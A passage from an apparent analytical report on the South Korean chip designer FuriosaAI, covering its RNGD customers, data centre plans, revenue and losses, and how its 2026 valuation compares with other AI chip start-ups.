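LG AI Research had only finished its trial of RNGD when FuriosaAI announced in July 2025 that LG had "adopted" the chip. Asia Business Daily reported that a joint product for businesses was due soon afterwards, and LG planned to offer its ChatEXAONE assistant across the group's companies.

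In February 2026 LG CNS, LG's IT services company, signed a memorandum of understanding with FuriosaAI to develop AI services for the public sector, according to Digital Today. Such a memorandum states intentions and normally obliges neither company to buy anything. By April, FuriosaAI and the telecoms company LG U+ had launched an "appliance", a ready-to-run system that combines RNGD with a Korean AI model. On 13 July, 이 still described the use of RNGD in LG's live services as being in the future. The first report of commercial use, in 권 (2026), *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*, came in September, almost two years after LG began its trial.

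Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, moved faster. It began working with FuriosaAI in September 2025, according to FuriosaAI (2026), and in April it announced a subscription service for renting RNGD cards. Kim (2026) reported the launch on 20 July in *Samsung SDS Launches NPUaaS Based on FuriosaAI's 'Renegade'*. Customers choose one, two, four or eight cards and use them over the internet, so a company can try RNGD without buying a server. Samsung SDS also offers the cards in a separate cloud for public bodies with strict security rules.

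Samsung SDS collects the rent. FuriosaAI presumably earns its money when Samsung SDS buys cards, although the two may have agreed to share the rent. Neither company's announcement gave the number of cards or the price. TSMC is making chips for 20,000 cards in 2026. Samsung SDS would need 625 eight-card servers to use even a quarter of them, which would be a lot for a new service.

Further orders will depend on whether anyone rents the cards. Samsung SDS also rents out GPUs on the same platform, so customers can easily compare them with RNGD and switch back if they find it awkward. FuriosaAI and Samsung SDS hope to win government users and software companies that have already tested the chip. They also want to run Samsung SDS's own AI services on RNGD, including those it provides to other Samsung companies. These services could be the most valuable source of demand, because one used every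 day across Samsung would need cards even without outside customers.

The third service, the one the public can see, writes the summaries at the top of search results on Daum, a web portal operated by AZX. Upstage and FuriosaAI signed a memorandum in June 2025 to run Upstage's language model, Solar, on RNGD, The Korea Times (2025) reported. On 15 July 2026 the two companies and AZX announced that Solar and RNGD were producing Daum's summaries, according to 정's *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다* (2026). The service has millions of users and generates about 500 million tokens a day, according to FuriosaAI's *Furiosa RNGD powers AI-generated overviews for millions of users on Daum* (2026).

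Five hundred million tokens a day is an average of about 5,800 a second. In FuriosaAI's published test with a small model, one RNGD card produced 1,293 tokens a second, so five cards could have kept up. Daum certainly needs more, because Solar is probably a much larger model, traffic is heavier at some hours, and the model has to read several web pages before it writes a summary. But if these factors multiplied the requirement by 50, Daum would need only about 220 cards, or 1% of the year's output.

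Daum's use of RNGD is good evidence that the card and its software can serve the public all day. It is weak evidence of large sales, because FuriosaAI would need about 90 customers of that size to sell 20,000 cards. Selling thousands of cards to each of a few data centre operators would be more realistic.

At a conference in Seoul on 2 April, before the approval, FuriosaAI named ten partners besides LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage (*RENEGADE 2026 Summit*, 2026). Some, such as Lablup and Nota AI, make software that helps other companies use RNGD, so they are unlikely to buy many cards themselves. The European cloud provider Anexia and the Korean firm MegazoneCloud could become large customers, but the announcement gave no quantities for any partner.

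Samsung SDS was the most important customer FuriosaAI gained between the two funding rounds. Upstage's memorandum and the end of LG's trial both came before the bridge round closed in July 2025. In May 2026, investors may have seen draft contracts that never became public. Apart from any such drafts, their evidence of new demand was one rental service, due to open that July, and a list of partners. This gave them reason to expect some sales, but it could justify only a small part of a threefold rise in the share price.

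### The Stockholm data centre

On 4 August, nearly ten weeks after the approval, FuriosaAI announced a data centre project in Stockholm with Velox and I/ONX HPC. Velox is building the data centre and will run it. I/ONX, an American AI infrastructure company, will supply the computer systems, which will use GPUs alongside FuriosaAI's RNGD cards and software. I/ONX is therefore the likely buyer of the cards, and it will depend on Velox finding customers to rent the capacity.

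Jo, writing for The Investor, reported that FuriosaAI "will supply" more than 8,800 cards, and the Korean press used similar wording. In its more cautious English announcement, FuriosaAI (2026) wrote that I/ONX "plans to deploy" 1,800 cards in the first phase, with more than 7,000 planned for later phases. The companies still had to complete technical validation, software integration and supply planning. Buyers rarely commit irrevocably to thousands of chips before they finish validating them, so the 8,800 cards are best treated as a plan.

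Velox has broken ground on the data center, and Data Center Map's *Velox DCI Stockholm* lists the site as under construction. The first 2 megawatts of computing capacity should open in early 2027 and another 8 later that year. The last 5 megawatts have no published date.

The 8,800 cards would equal 44% of FuriosaAI's 2026 output of 20,000, but most of them would not come from that year's production. The first 1,800, or 9% of 2026 output, would have to arrive around the end of 2026. The other 7,000 would be 17.5% of the 40,000 cards planned for 2027, if Velox opened every phase that year. The Stockholm project would be a very large customer for FuriosaAI, but it does little to show who will buy the cards being made now.

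I/ONX could also change the mix of chips. At full power, 8,800 RNGD cards use about 1.6 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the site's planned 15 megawatts. GPUs and other equipment will use most of the rest. If RNGD disappoints in the first phase, I/ONX can install more GPUs in later phases and still open the data centre. There is also plenty of room to order more than 8,800 cards if the first phase goes well.

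### Lisbon and Singapore

FuriosaAI's new bases abroad are places to find and test customers, and they bring in no revenue by themselves. In July it was installing servers at a Lisbon data centre belonging to Equinix, a company that rents out space for other firms' computers, so that European businesses could try RNGD, according to FuriosaAI (2026). By mid-September it was running trials there. Its product manager, Yoon Ji-hoon, named start-ups, banks, insurers and governments as the main targets in 권 (2026), *에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다*. (The article also quotes Yoon as planning to make 100,000 cards a month. That would be 60 times the 2026 production rate and must be a mistake.)

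The Singapore subsidiary, announced on 11 September, handles sales and technical support for Asia and the Pacific. Like Lisbon, it will take customers from first tests to full installation. A week later in Seoul, FuriosaAI agreed to sell AI infrastructure jointly with Okestro, a Korean cloud software company. They will start with customer trials, then expand into the public sector and finance, according to 한 (2026), *오케스트로-퓨리오사AI, 국산 NPU 상용화 맞손…공공·금융 시장 공략*.

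Samsung SDS took ten months from the start of its work with FuriosaAI to launch a live service, Upstage took about thirteen months from its memorandum, and LG took almost two years. At that pace, a customer who first tested RNGD in September 2026 would go live between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028. Most of the cards planned for 2027 will therefore have to go to companies that were already using or testing RNGD by late 2026. Later customers may be quicker, since the software has improved and Samsung SDS can now rent them cards immediately.

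### Revenue and losses

FuriosaAI's sales rose by about 80% in 2025, from roughly 3.1 billion won ($2.3 million) to 5.7 billion won. The Series D valued the company at 3.8 trillion won, or about 670 times its 2025 sales. The bridge round had valued it at about 320 times its 2024 sales. The 3.8-fold rise in valuation therefore combines a 1.8-fold rise in sales with a 2.1-fold rise in the ratio of valuation to sales.

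This overstates the importance of sales growth. Revenue increased by 2.6 billion won, about what 230 cards would bring in at $8,000 each, the approximate list price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 until August 2026. One medium-sized delivery could have produced the whole increase. The increase also preceded mass production of RNGD, so most of it must have come from early RNGD units, the older Warboy chip or development work. Investors would have learned very little from it about demand for RNGD in 2027.

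ETNews reported FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue in July but did not give a profit or loss. Tae Yoon-seon of KB Securities had warned in June that revenue was modest and losses were continuing, according to Financial News. The 2025 loss was probably many times larger than sales. FuriosaAI may have spent about $55 million more than it earned in 2024, according to the earlier rough estimate from that year's accounts, and its costs are very unlikely to have fallen while it prepared for mass production. It is also reportedly working with Broadcom on a project worth more than 200 billion won to produce its third-generation chip. The project will presumably add to costs well before it adds to sales.

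A separate accounting charge on preferred shares, which probably inflated the 2024 loss, could make the reported loss for 2026 very large. The company's pre-Series D shares rose in value by about 2 trillion won. If half of them were preferred shares that count as debt, the charge would be about 1 trillion won ($750 million), more than the cash the company raised in the round.

The October announcement of the Series D left it unclear how sales were going in 2026. 전 reported that RNGD was established at LG AI Research, Samsung SDS and Daum, but gave no revenue or order value. The list did not include the Stockholm data centre, which makes sense because it had yet to open.

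FuriosaAI argues that sales follow production. It could not deliver thousands of cards before January 2026, so its 2025 revenue reflects what it could supply more than what customers wanted. A person in the investment industry similarly told ETNews that AI chips take considerable time to go from development through customer testing and production to revenue. According to a July report, growing demand had led FuriosaAI to bring forward its plans to make more cards.

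The argument is convincing for 2025, but it will be much less so when the 2026 accounts appear, because FuriosaAI will have had cards to sell for most of the year. If it sold all 20,000 at $7,000 each, revenue would be $140 million, about 35 times the 2025 figure. Revenue of $20 million would still be a fivefold increase, but it would mean that most of the cards were unsold in stock or out on trial. Tae was more hopeful than the warning about losses suggests, and expected the state's money to help FuriosaAI overcome its financing difficulties and expand production, though more production doesn't guarantee more sales.

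### How many cards would justify the price?

If investors valued FuriosaAI at ten times its yearly sales, a $2.9 billion valuation would require $290 million in annual revenue. That is 380 billion won, 67 times its 2025 revenue. If all of it came from the 40,000 cards planned for 2027, each card would have to bring in $7,250.

A price of $7,250 for RNGD looks achievable, though large customers will expect discounts. RNGD would cost less than half as much as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, now listed at $16,000, and use less electricity, which might well persuade a customer to accept half the memory and less familiar software. FuriosaAI also sells complete servers, which bring in more money per card, but part of that pays for components it buys from others.

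Selling enough cards is harder. The next table keeps the multiple at ten and changes the number sold in a year.

| Cards sold in a year | Revenue at $7,250 a card | Valuation at ten times sales | Price per card needed for $2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $363 million | $3.6 billion | $5,800 |
| 40,000 | $290 million | $2.9 billion | $7,250 |
| 20,000 | $145 million | $1.45 billion | $14,500 |
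| 8,800 (the whole Stockholm plan) | $64 million | $640 million | $33,000 |

If only half of the 40,000 cards sold, FuriosaAI would have to charge $14,500 each to support the same valuation. That is close to the new list price of Nvidia's card, so customers would have little reason to risk buying from a smaller supplier. At $7,250 each, the company would be worth half its Series D valuation. It would also have spent money on 20,000 unsold cards, which would lose value as newer chips came out.

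The multiple of ten is only an illustration. Investors who expected sales to double again the following year might pay 20 times sales, in which case selling 20,000 cards a year at $7,250 would justify the $2.9 billion valuation. If they thought Nvidia would soon force down the price of RNGD, they might pay only three times sales. FuriosaAI would then have to sell about 133,000 cards a year, roughly three times what it plans to make in 2027.

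At a valuation of $2.9 billion, the investors would also only break even. A return of 25% a year would require a valuation of about $4.5 billion by October 2028. If the company were valued at ten times its annual sales and charged $7,250 a card, it would have to sell 62,000 RNGD cards a year to reach that valuation, more than it plans to produce in 2027.

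## What investors were paying for other AI chip companies

Investors also paid much more for other AI chip companies in 2026 than they had a year or two earlier. The closest comparison is Rebellions, another South Korean designer of inference chips. Its share price roughly doubled, and FuriosaAI's tripled over a similar period. The rise across the sector therefore probably explains much of FuriosaAI's increase, but not all of it.

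### Why inference chips were in demand

One reason was the spread of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. A chatbot usually calls the model once per question, while an agent may call it dozens of times per task and often has to reprocess its earlier work each time. A company that moves from chatbots to agents can therefore need many times more inference for the same number of staff. *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the example of the trading firm Virtu Financial, which keeps a start-up's servers on its own premises to run AI trading agents.

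The cost of each answer matters more as the number of answers grows. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, called inference "highly cost-sensitive" in an interview for *Backed by Samsung, SK Hynix, and the Korean government* (Gordon, 2026). He thought a $2 price difference could lead a customer to choose OpenAI over Anthropic. Such price sensitivity gives AI companies good reason to try cheaper chips.

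Nvidia's profits left plenty of room for cheaper rivals. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, just as FuriosaAI closed its bridge round, Nvidia had revenue of $46.7 billion, 56% more than a year earlier, according to Samil PwC's *K-팹리스일병구하기* (2025). Its operating margin was 61%, so its operating profit for the quarter was about ten times FuriosaAI's October 2026 valuation. But Nvidia could afford to cut prices if a rival became a serious threat, and its software makes customers reluctant to leave. Samil PwC concluded that Nvidia still had no real challenger in AI chips.

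Many customers could not get Nvidia's chips quickly. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chipmaker Cerebras, told analysts in November 2026 that long waits for GPUs were helping his company sell hardware (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

The shortage of electricity favours efficient chips such as RNGD, but it can also delay chip sales. If a data centre opens two years late for lack of power, its operator buys no chips for it in the meantime.

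### The memory shortage

Memory makers began moving production from ordinary memory to HBM in 2025, which pushed up the price of ordinary memory too, according to Samil PwC. Both prices affect FuriosaAI, because its RNGD cards need HBM and the servers they run in need ordinary memory.

FuriosaAI has secured memory for more than 40,000 cards in 2027. If its contracts fix the price and HBM then rises by $10 per gigabyte, the company would save $480 on each 48 GB card. On 40,000 cards, that would be about $19 million, or less than 1% of its valuation.

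Having the memory at all is worth much more. At $7,250 a card, 40,000 cards would bring in $290 million, and a rival without HBM could not make those sales. The shortage also limits how fast FuriosaAI can grow. If a large customer suddenly wanted another 20,000 cards, FuriosaAI would have to find 40,000 more stacks of HBM in a very tight market.

Rebellions is better placed than FuriosaAI to get memory. Its shareholders include Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips, and its backers include SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, according to Gordon. But it needs more memory, since its REBEL-Quad chip uses 144 GB of HBM, three times as much as FuriosaAI's RNGD.

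### Rebellions and DeepX

Rebellions raised $250 million at a $1.4 billion valuation in September 2025, from investors including the British chip designer Arm, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025). In March 2026 it raised another $400 million in a round that the National Growth Fund co-led. 황 (2026) put its valuation at $2.3 billion in *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토*, and Gordon still used that figure in November.

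DeepX designs chips that run AI inside robots, cameras and other devices. In August 2026 it raised the first part of a Series D at a valuation of $2.2 billion, about four times its previous valuation (Dina, 2026, *DeepX hits $2.2bn on chips that run AI outside the data centre*). The new valuation was 3.14 trillion won, according to 钛媒体's *韩国芯片独角兽DeepX估值飙升4倍至22亿美元*.

The table compares both companies with FuriosaAI. The 2024 sales come from Samil PwC and the 2025 sales from ETNews. The step-up is the new pre-money valuation divided by the previous valuation, and the last row is the latest valuation in won divided by 2025 sales.

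| | Rebellions | FuriosaAI | DeepX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous valuation | $1.4 billion (September 2025) | $735 million (July 2025) | About $550 million (by September 2025) |
| Latest valuation | $2.3 billion (March 2026) | $2.9 billion (October 2026) | $2.2 billion (August 2026) |
| Latest valuation in won | 3.4 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 3.14 trillion |
| Rise in valuation | 1.6 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
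| Step-up in share price | 1.4 times | 3.1 times | 3.9 times |
| Sales in 2024 | 10.4 billion won | 3.0 billion won | 0.28 billion won |
| Sales in 2025 | 32 billion won | 5.7 billion won | 3.3 billion won |
| Sales multiple | 106 | 670 | 950 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The table uses Wowtale's 3.4 trillion won for Rebellions because ETNews probably confused the company with FuriosaAI. ETNews also gave a lower figure for DeepX, 2.85 trillion won, a week before the August deal. Samil PwC's figure for FuriosaAI's 2024 sales is slightly below the 3.1 billion won converted from the reported dollar figure, so sales may have grown about 90% in 2025 instead of 80%.

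Rebellions was the largest of the three by sales, but its sales may depend on friendly customers. Sunghyun Park, its chief executive, told Gordon that the government had asked the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT to buy from it. Park also said the government had chosen Rebellions as its only champion, although the National Growth Fund later invested more in FuriosaAI.

DeepX's valuation is the least reliable. Two existing shareholders, BNW Investment and DS Asset Management, paid 42 billion won ($29 million) for about 1.3% of the company, and the new price raised the paper value of the shares they already owned. The further $209 million that DeepX was negotiating would be a better test, especially if it came from new investors. DeepX had still made commercial progress, winning more than 30 production contracts from customers in eight countries by April, according to 中财网's *AI芯片设计商DeepX估值暴涨至22亿美元*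 (2026).

### Groq's deal with Nvidia

Groq, an American maker of inference chips, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $750 million at a post-money valuation of $6.9 billion (Groq, 2025). Its backers included Infinitum and Cisco, which both later invested in FuriosaAI.

About three months later, Nvidia agreed to a roughly $20 billion deal to license Groq's inference technology, and key Groq staff moved to Nvidia, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026). The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still sell its technology to others, but the deal was worth 2.9 times investors' September valuation of the whole company.

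This is probably the most important foreign price for understanding FuriosaAI's, because news of FuriosaAI's plan to raise money came out the following month, in January, along with the industry estimate of about 3 trillion won. Anyone considering the shares then had just seen the world's largest AI chip company pay a very high price for a small competitor's work.

The same multiple doesn't apply to FuriosaAI, though. Nvidia was buying technology and people for its own products, and it could spread the cost over very large sales. FuriosaAI's investors would benefit only if a large company made a similar offer and Paik, who had turned down Meta, accepted it.

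Groq set out to raise $650 million to rebuild itself as a cloud service for inference, Dina (2026) reported in June in *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*. In August it closed a $350 million round at a $3.5 billion valuation, with Nvidia among the investors, according to *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026). The drop from $6.9 billion is weak evidence about prices for AI chip companies in general, because Groq had lost its founder and licensed its main asset to Nvidia.

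### Other foreign companies

Several foreign start-ups raised money at much higher valuations than FuriosaAI's in the second half of 2026. SambaNova was valued at $11 billion in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*), and Etched at $21 billion in August (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). SiMa.ai, an American company in the same business as DeepX, was the exception, at $1.45 billion (Dina, 2026, *SiMa.ai raises $150m at $1.45bn valuation to rival Nvidia at the edge*).

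| Company | Date in 2026 | Money raised | Valuation | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SambaNova | July | $1 billion | $11 billion | Inference chip introduced in February |
| Etched | August | $700 million | $21 billion | Inference racks, the first installed at a customer in July |
| SiMa.ai | September | $150 million | $1.45 billion | Low-power chips for robots, drones and cars |
| Tenstorrent | October | $1.5 billion | $6.2 billion | AI servers, workstations and cards |
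| FuriosaAI | October | $620 million | $2.9 billion | RNGD, in mass production since January |

FuriosaAI looks cheap beside Etched, which was valued at $21 billion, about seven times as much, although it had only just delivered its first rack. Etched's first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, also led the funding round. Etched's valuation had already doubled to $10.3 billion in July, and it doubled again within four weeks.

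These rounds came too late to affect FuriosaAI's price, but they could have made that price more attractive to the foreign investors who joined later. An investor who had just seen Etched raise money at $21 billion might well have found $2.9 billion reasonable for a company already producing thousands of cards.

Unlike all of these companies, Cerebras is already listed and has substantial sales. It expects "core" revenue of $940–960 million in 2026, excluding some accounting adjustments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). At the end of September it had $26 billion in unfilled orders, about 27 times that expected revenue, though a large part came from one customer, OpenAI.

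Cerebras's third-quarter results were less encouraging for FuriosaAI, which sells cards. Cerebras's revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% from a year earlier to $142 million, while its hardware revenue fell 29% to $69 million. Customers apparently wanted fast chips but preferred to rent them. If buyers treat RNGD the same way, FuriosaAI will depend more on partners such as Samsung SDS that buy its cards and rent them out.

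### How much of the rise was general

The three Korean companies were each valued at between 3.1 and 3.8 trillion won, a narrow range given how different their businesses are. DeepX's main chip uses about 5 watts and 2 GB of ordinary memory, while Rebellions' REBEL-Quad uses about 350 watts. Rebellions' 2025 sales were almost ten times DeepX's.

If investors had valued each company at 106 times sales, as they did Rebellions, FuriosaAI would have been worth about 600 billion won and DeepX about 350 billion. Investors evidently gave little weight to current sales. They seem to have had a rough figure in mind for what a leading Korean AI chip company should be worth, and that figure had risen a lot since 2024.

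DeepX's valuation also quadrupled, although some of the explanations for FuriosaAI's rise do not apply to it. Its main chip does not need HBM or a data centre, and the first part of its Series D came from two private firms, without a direct investment by the National Growth Fund. DeepX's rise suggests that investors were paying more for many kinds of AI chip companies, although its sales had also grown twelvefold from almost nothing.

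Rebellions is a better guide to how much valuations rose in general, because it sells to the same kind of customer as FuriosaAI. Its step-up of 1.4 in the table covers only six months, so a fair comparison has to start earlier. Samil PwC reported that Rebellions' valuation passed 1 trillion won in 2024, when it merged with Sapeon, another Korean chip designer. FuriosaAI's valuation was almost the same after its bridge round.

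The calculation has two steps:

1. In September 2025 Rebellions was worth $1.4 billion, or about 1.96 trillion won. Without the $250 million it had just raised, that was 1.61 trillion, at most 1.61 times its value at the merger.
2. In March 2026 it was worth 3.4 trillion won, or 2.76 trillion without the new money. That was 1.41 times the September valuation.

Together these imply that the share price rose at most about 2.3 times, compared with three times for FuriosaAI. The starting point is rough because the two merging companies negotiated it to divide up shares, and no outside investor paid it in cash.

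Part of Rebellions' 2.3-fold rise in valuation came from its own growth. Its sales tripled in 2025, while its sales multiple rose only from about 97 at the merger to 106. The National Growth Fund may also have pushed up its valuation, as it may have done for FuriosaAI. Allowing for both, a reasonable guess is that AI chip valuations generally rose 1.5 to 2 times, though the estimate can't be much more precise.

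FuriosaAI's multiple roughly doubled over its two rounds, so investors became more optimistic about it than about Rebellions. FuriosaAI was further along with its current chip. RNGD had been in mass production since January, while in July Rebellions was still preparing to increase production of its second-generation chip before listing. The optimism did not come from better specifications. By Samil PwC's figures, Rebellions' REBEL-Quad reads 4,800 GB from memory per second, or 13.7 GB per watt, compared with 10 for RNGD (8.3 at RNGD's current power rating).

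Part of FuriosaAI's larger gain could also simply be catching up, if the bridge round undervalued it.

### What a handful of companies can show

These comparisons are good evidence that FuriosaAI's rise was not unique. They are much weaker evidence of how much of it was part of a general rise in AI chip company valuations, partly because there are so few comparisons.

These prices are not independent. KDB invested in both Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and Infinitum and Cisco invested in both Groq and FuriosaAI. Investors also use one company's latest round to justify the price of another's. If a fund overpaid for Rebellions in March, that could easily have inflated FuriosaAI's price in May.

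The companies in the news are the ones that managed to raise money. A start-up whose investors refuse to pay more tends to raise a small sum quietly or nothing at all. Samil PwC cited a Korea International Trade Association finding that 95% of Korean fabless start-ups had not got beyond early-stage funding. The general rise in valuations would probably look smaller if it included the companies that failed to raise money.

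### Were these prices a bubble?

Prices are in a bubble when investors pay more than any reasonable forecast of profits would support, usually because they expect to resell at a higher price. High valuations relative to sales are not enough on their own to show that young chip companies are in a bubble.

Etched is the best example for those who see a bubble. Its valuation doubled in less than four weeks, and a company's long-term prospects rarely change that fast. Its lead investor was also its customer. That investor may have known the product unusually well, but Etched's first sale and its new valuation both depended on the same firm. Nvidia's investments in Etched and Groq are even harder to interpret, because Nvidia may benefit from access to a rival's technology even if the shares do badly.

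Investors in listed companies were also more cautious than those in private ones. Cerebras's shares fell sharply in August 2026 despite a solid forecast. Gordon described the stock market in November as sceptical of AI shares, with several data-centre companies shelving their listings. Rebellions and FuriosaAI had already postponed theirs.

One argument against a bubble is that these companies are small next to Nvidia. The five start-ups in the foreign table, together with Groq, Rebellions and DeepX, had a combined valuation of about $51 billion. At ten times sales, they would need combined revenue of $5.1 billion a year to justify that valuation, which is less than 3% of Nvidia's annualized revenue of $187 billion in mid-2025. Another argument is that there is demand for alternatives to Nvidia, as Cerebras's orders show.

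That comparison is somewhat generous to the start-ups. Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from training and from complete systems that most start-ups cannot replace. Large technology companies are also designing their own chips, which takes away some of the best potential customers. And even if the group reaches $5.1 billion, one or two companies could make nearly all the sales, leaving investors in the others with losses.

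A small chance of a very large sale can also justify a high price. If an investor thought FuriosaAI had a one-in-seven chance of a $20 billion deal like Groq's, that chance alone would be worth almost $2.9 billion, before discounting for the time until the deal. A one-in-twenty chance would be worth $1 billion. Nobody can estimate such odds well, so two investors could reach prices that differ by a factor of three without either being caught up in a mania.

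The evidence for a bubble is strong for Etched but much weaker for the group as a whole. FuriosaAI falls in between, because its valuation was modest by American standards but very high relative to its sales. That valuation rose partly because other AI chip companies' valuations did, so it could fall if theirs do, even if RNGD sells well.

Rebellions' listing will probably be the first real test in South Korea. It plans to list on the main Korean exchange in the first half of 2027 and may later offer shares in the United States, 황 reported. Wang (2026), in *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips*, saw the listing as a test of whether private investors' enthusiasm would carry over to the stock market. If the market values Rebellions well below 3.4 trillion won, FuriosaAI will find it hard to defend a higher valuation with a fraction of Rebellions' 2025 sales.
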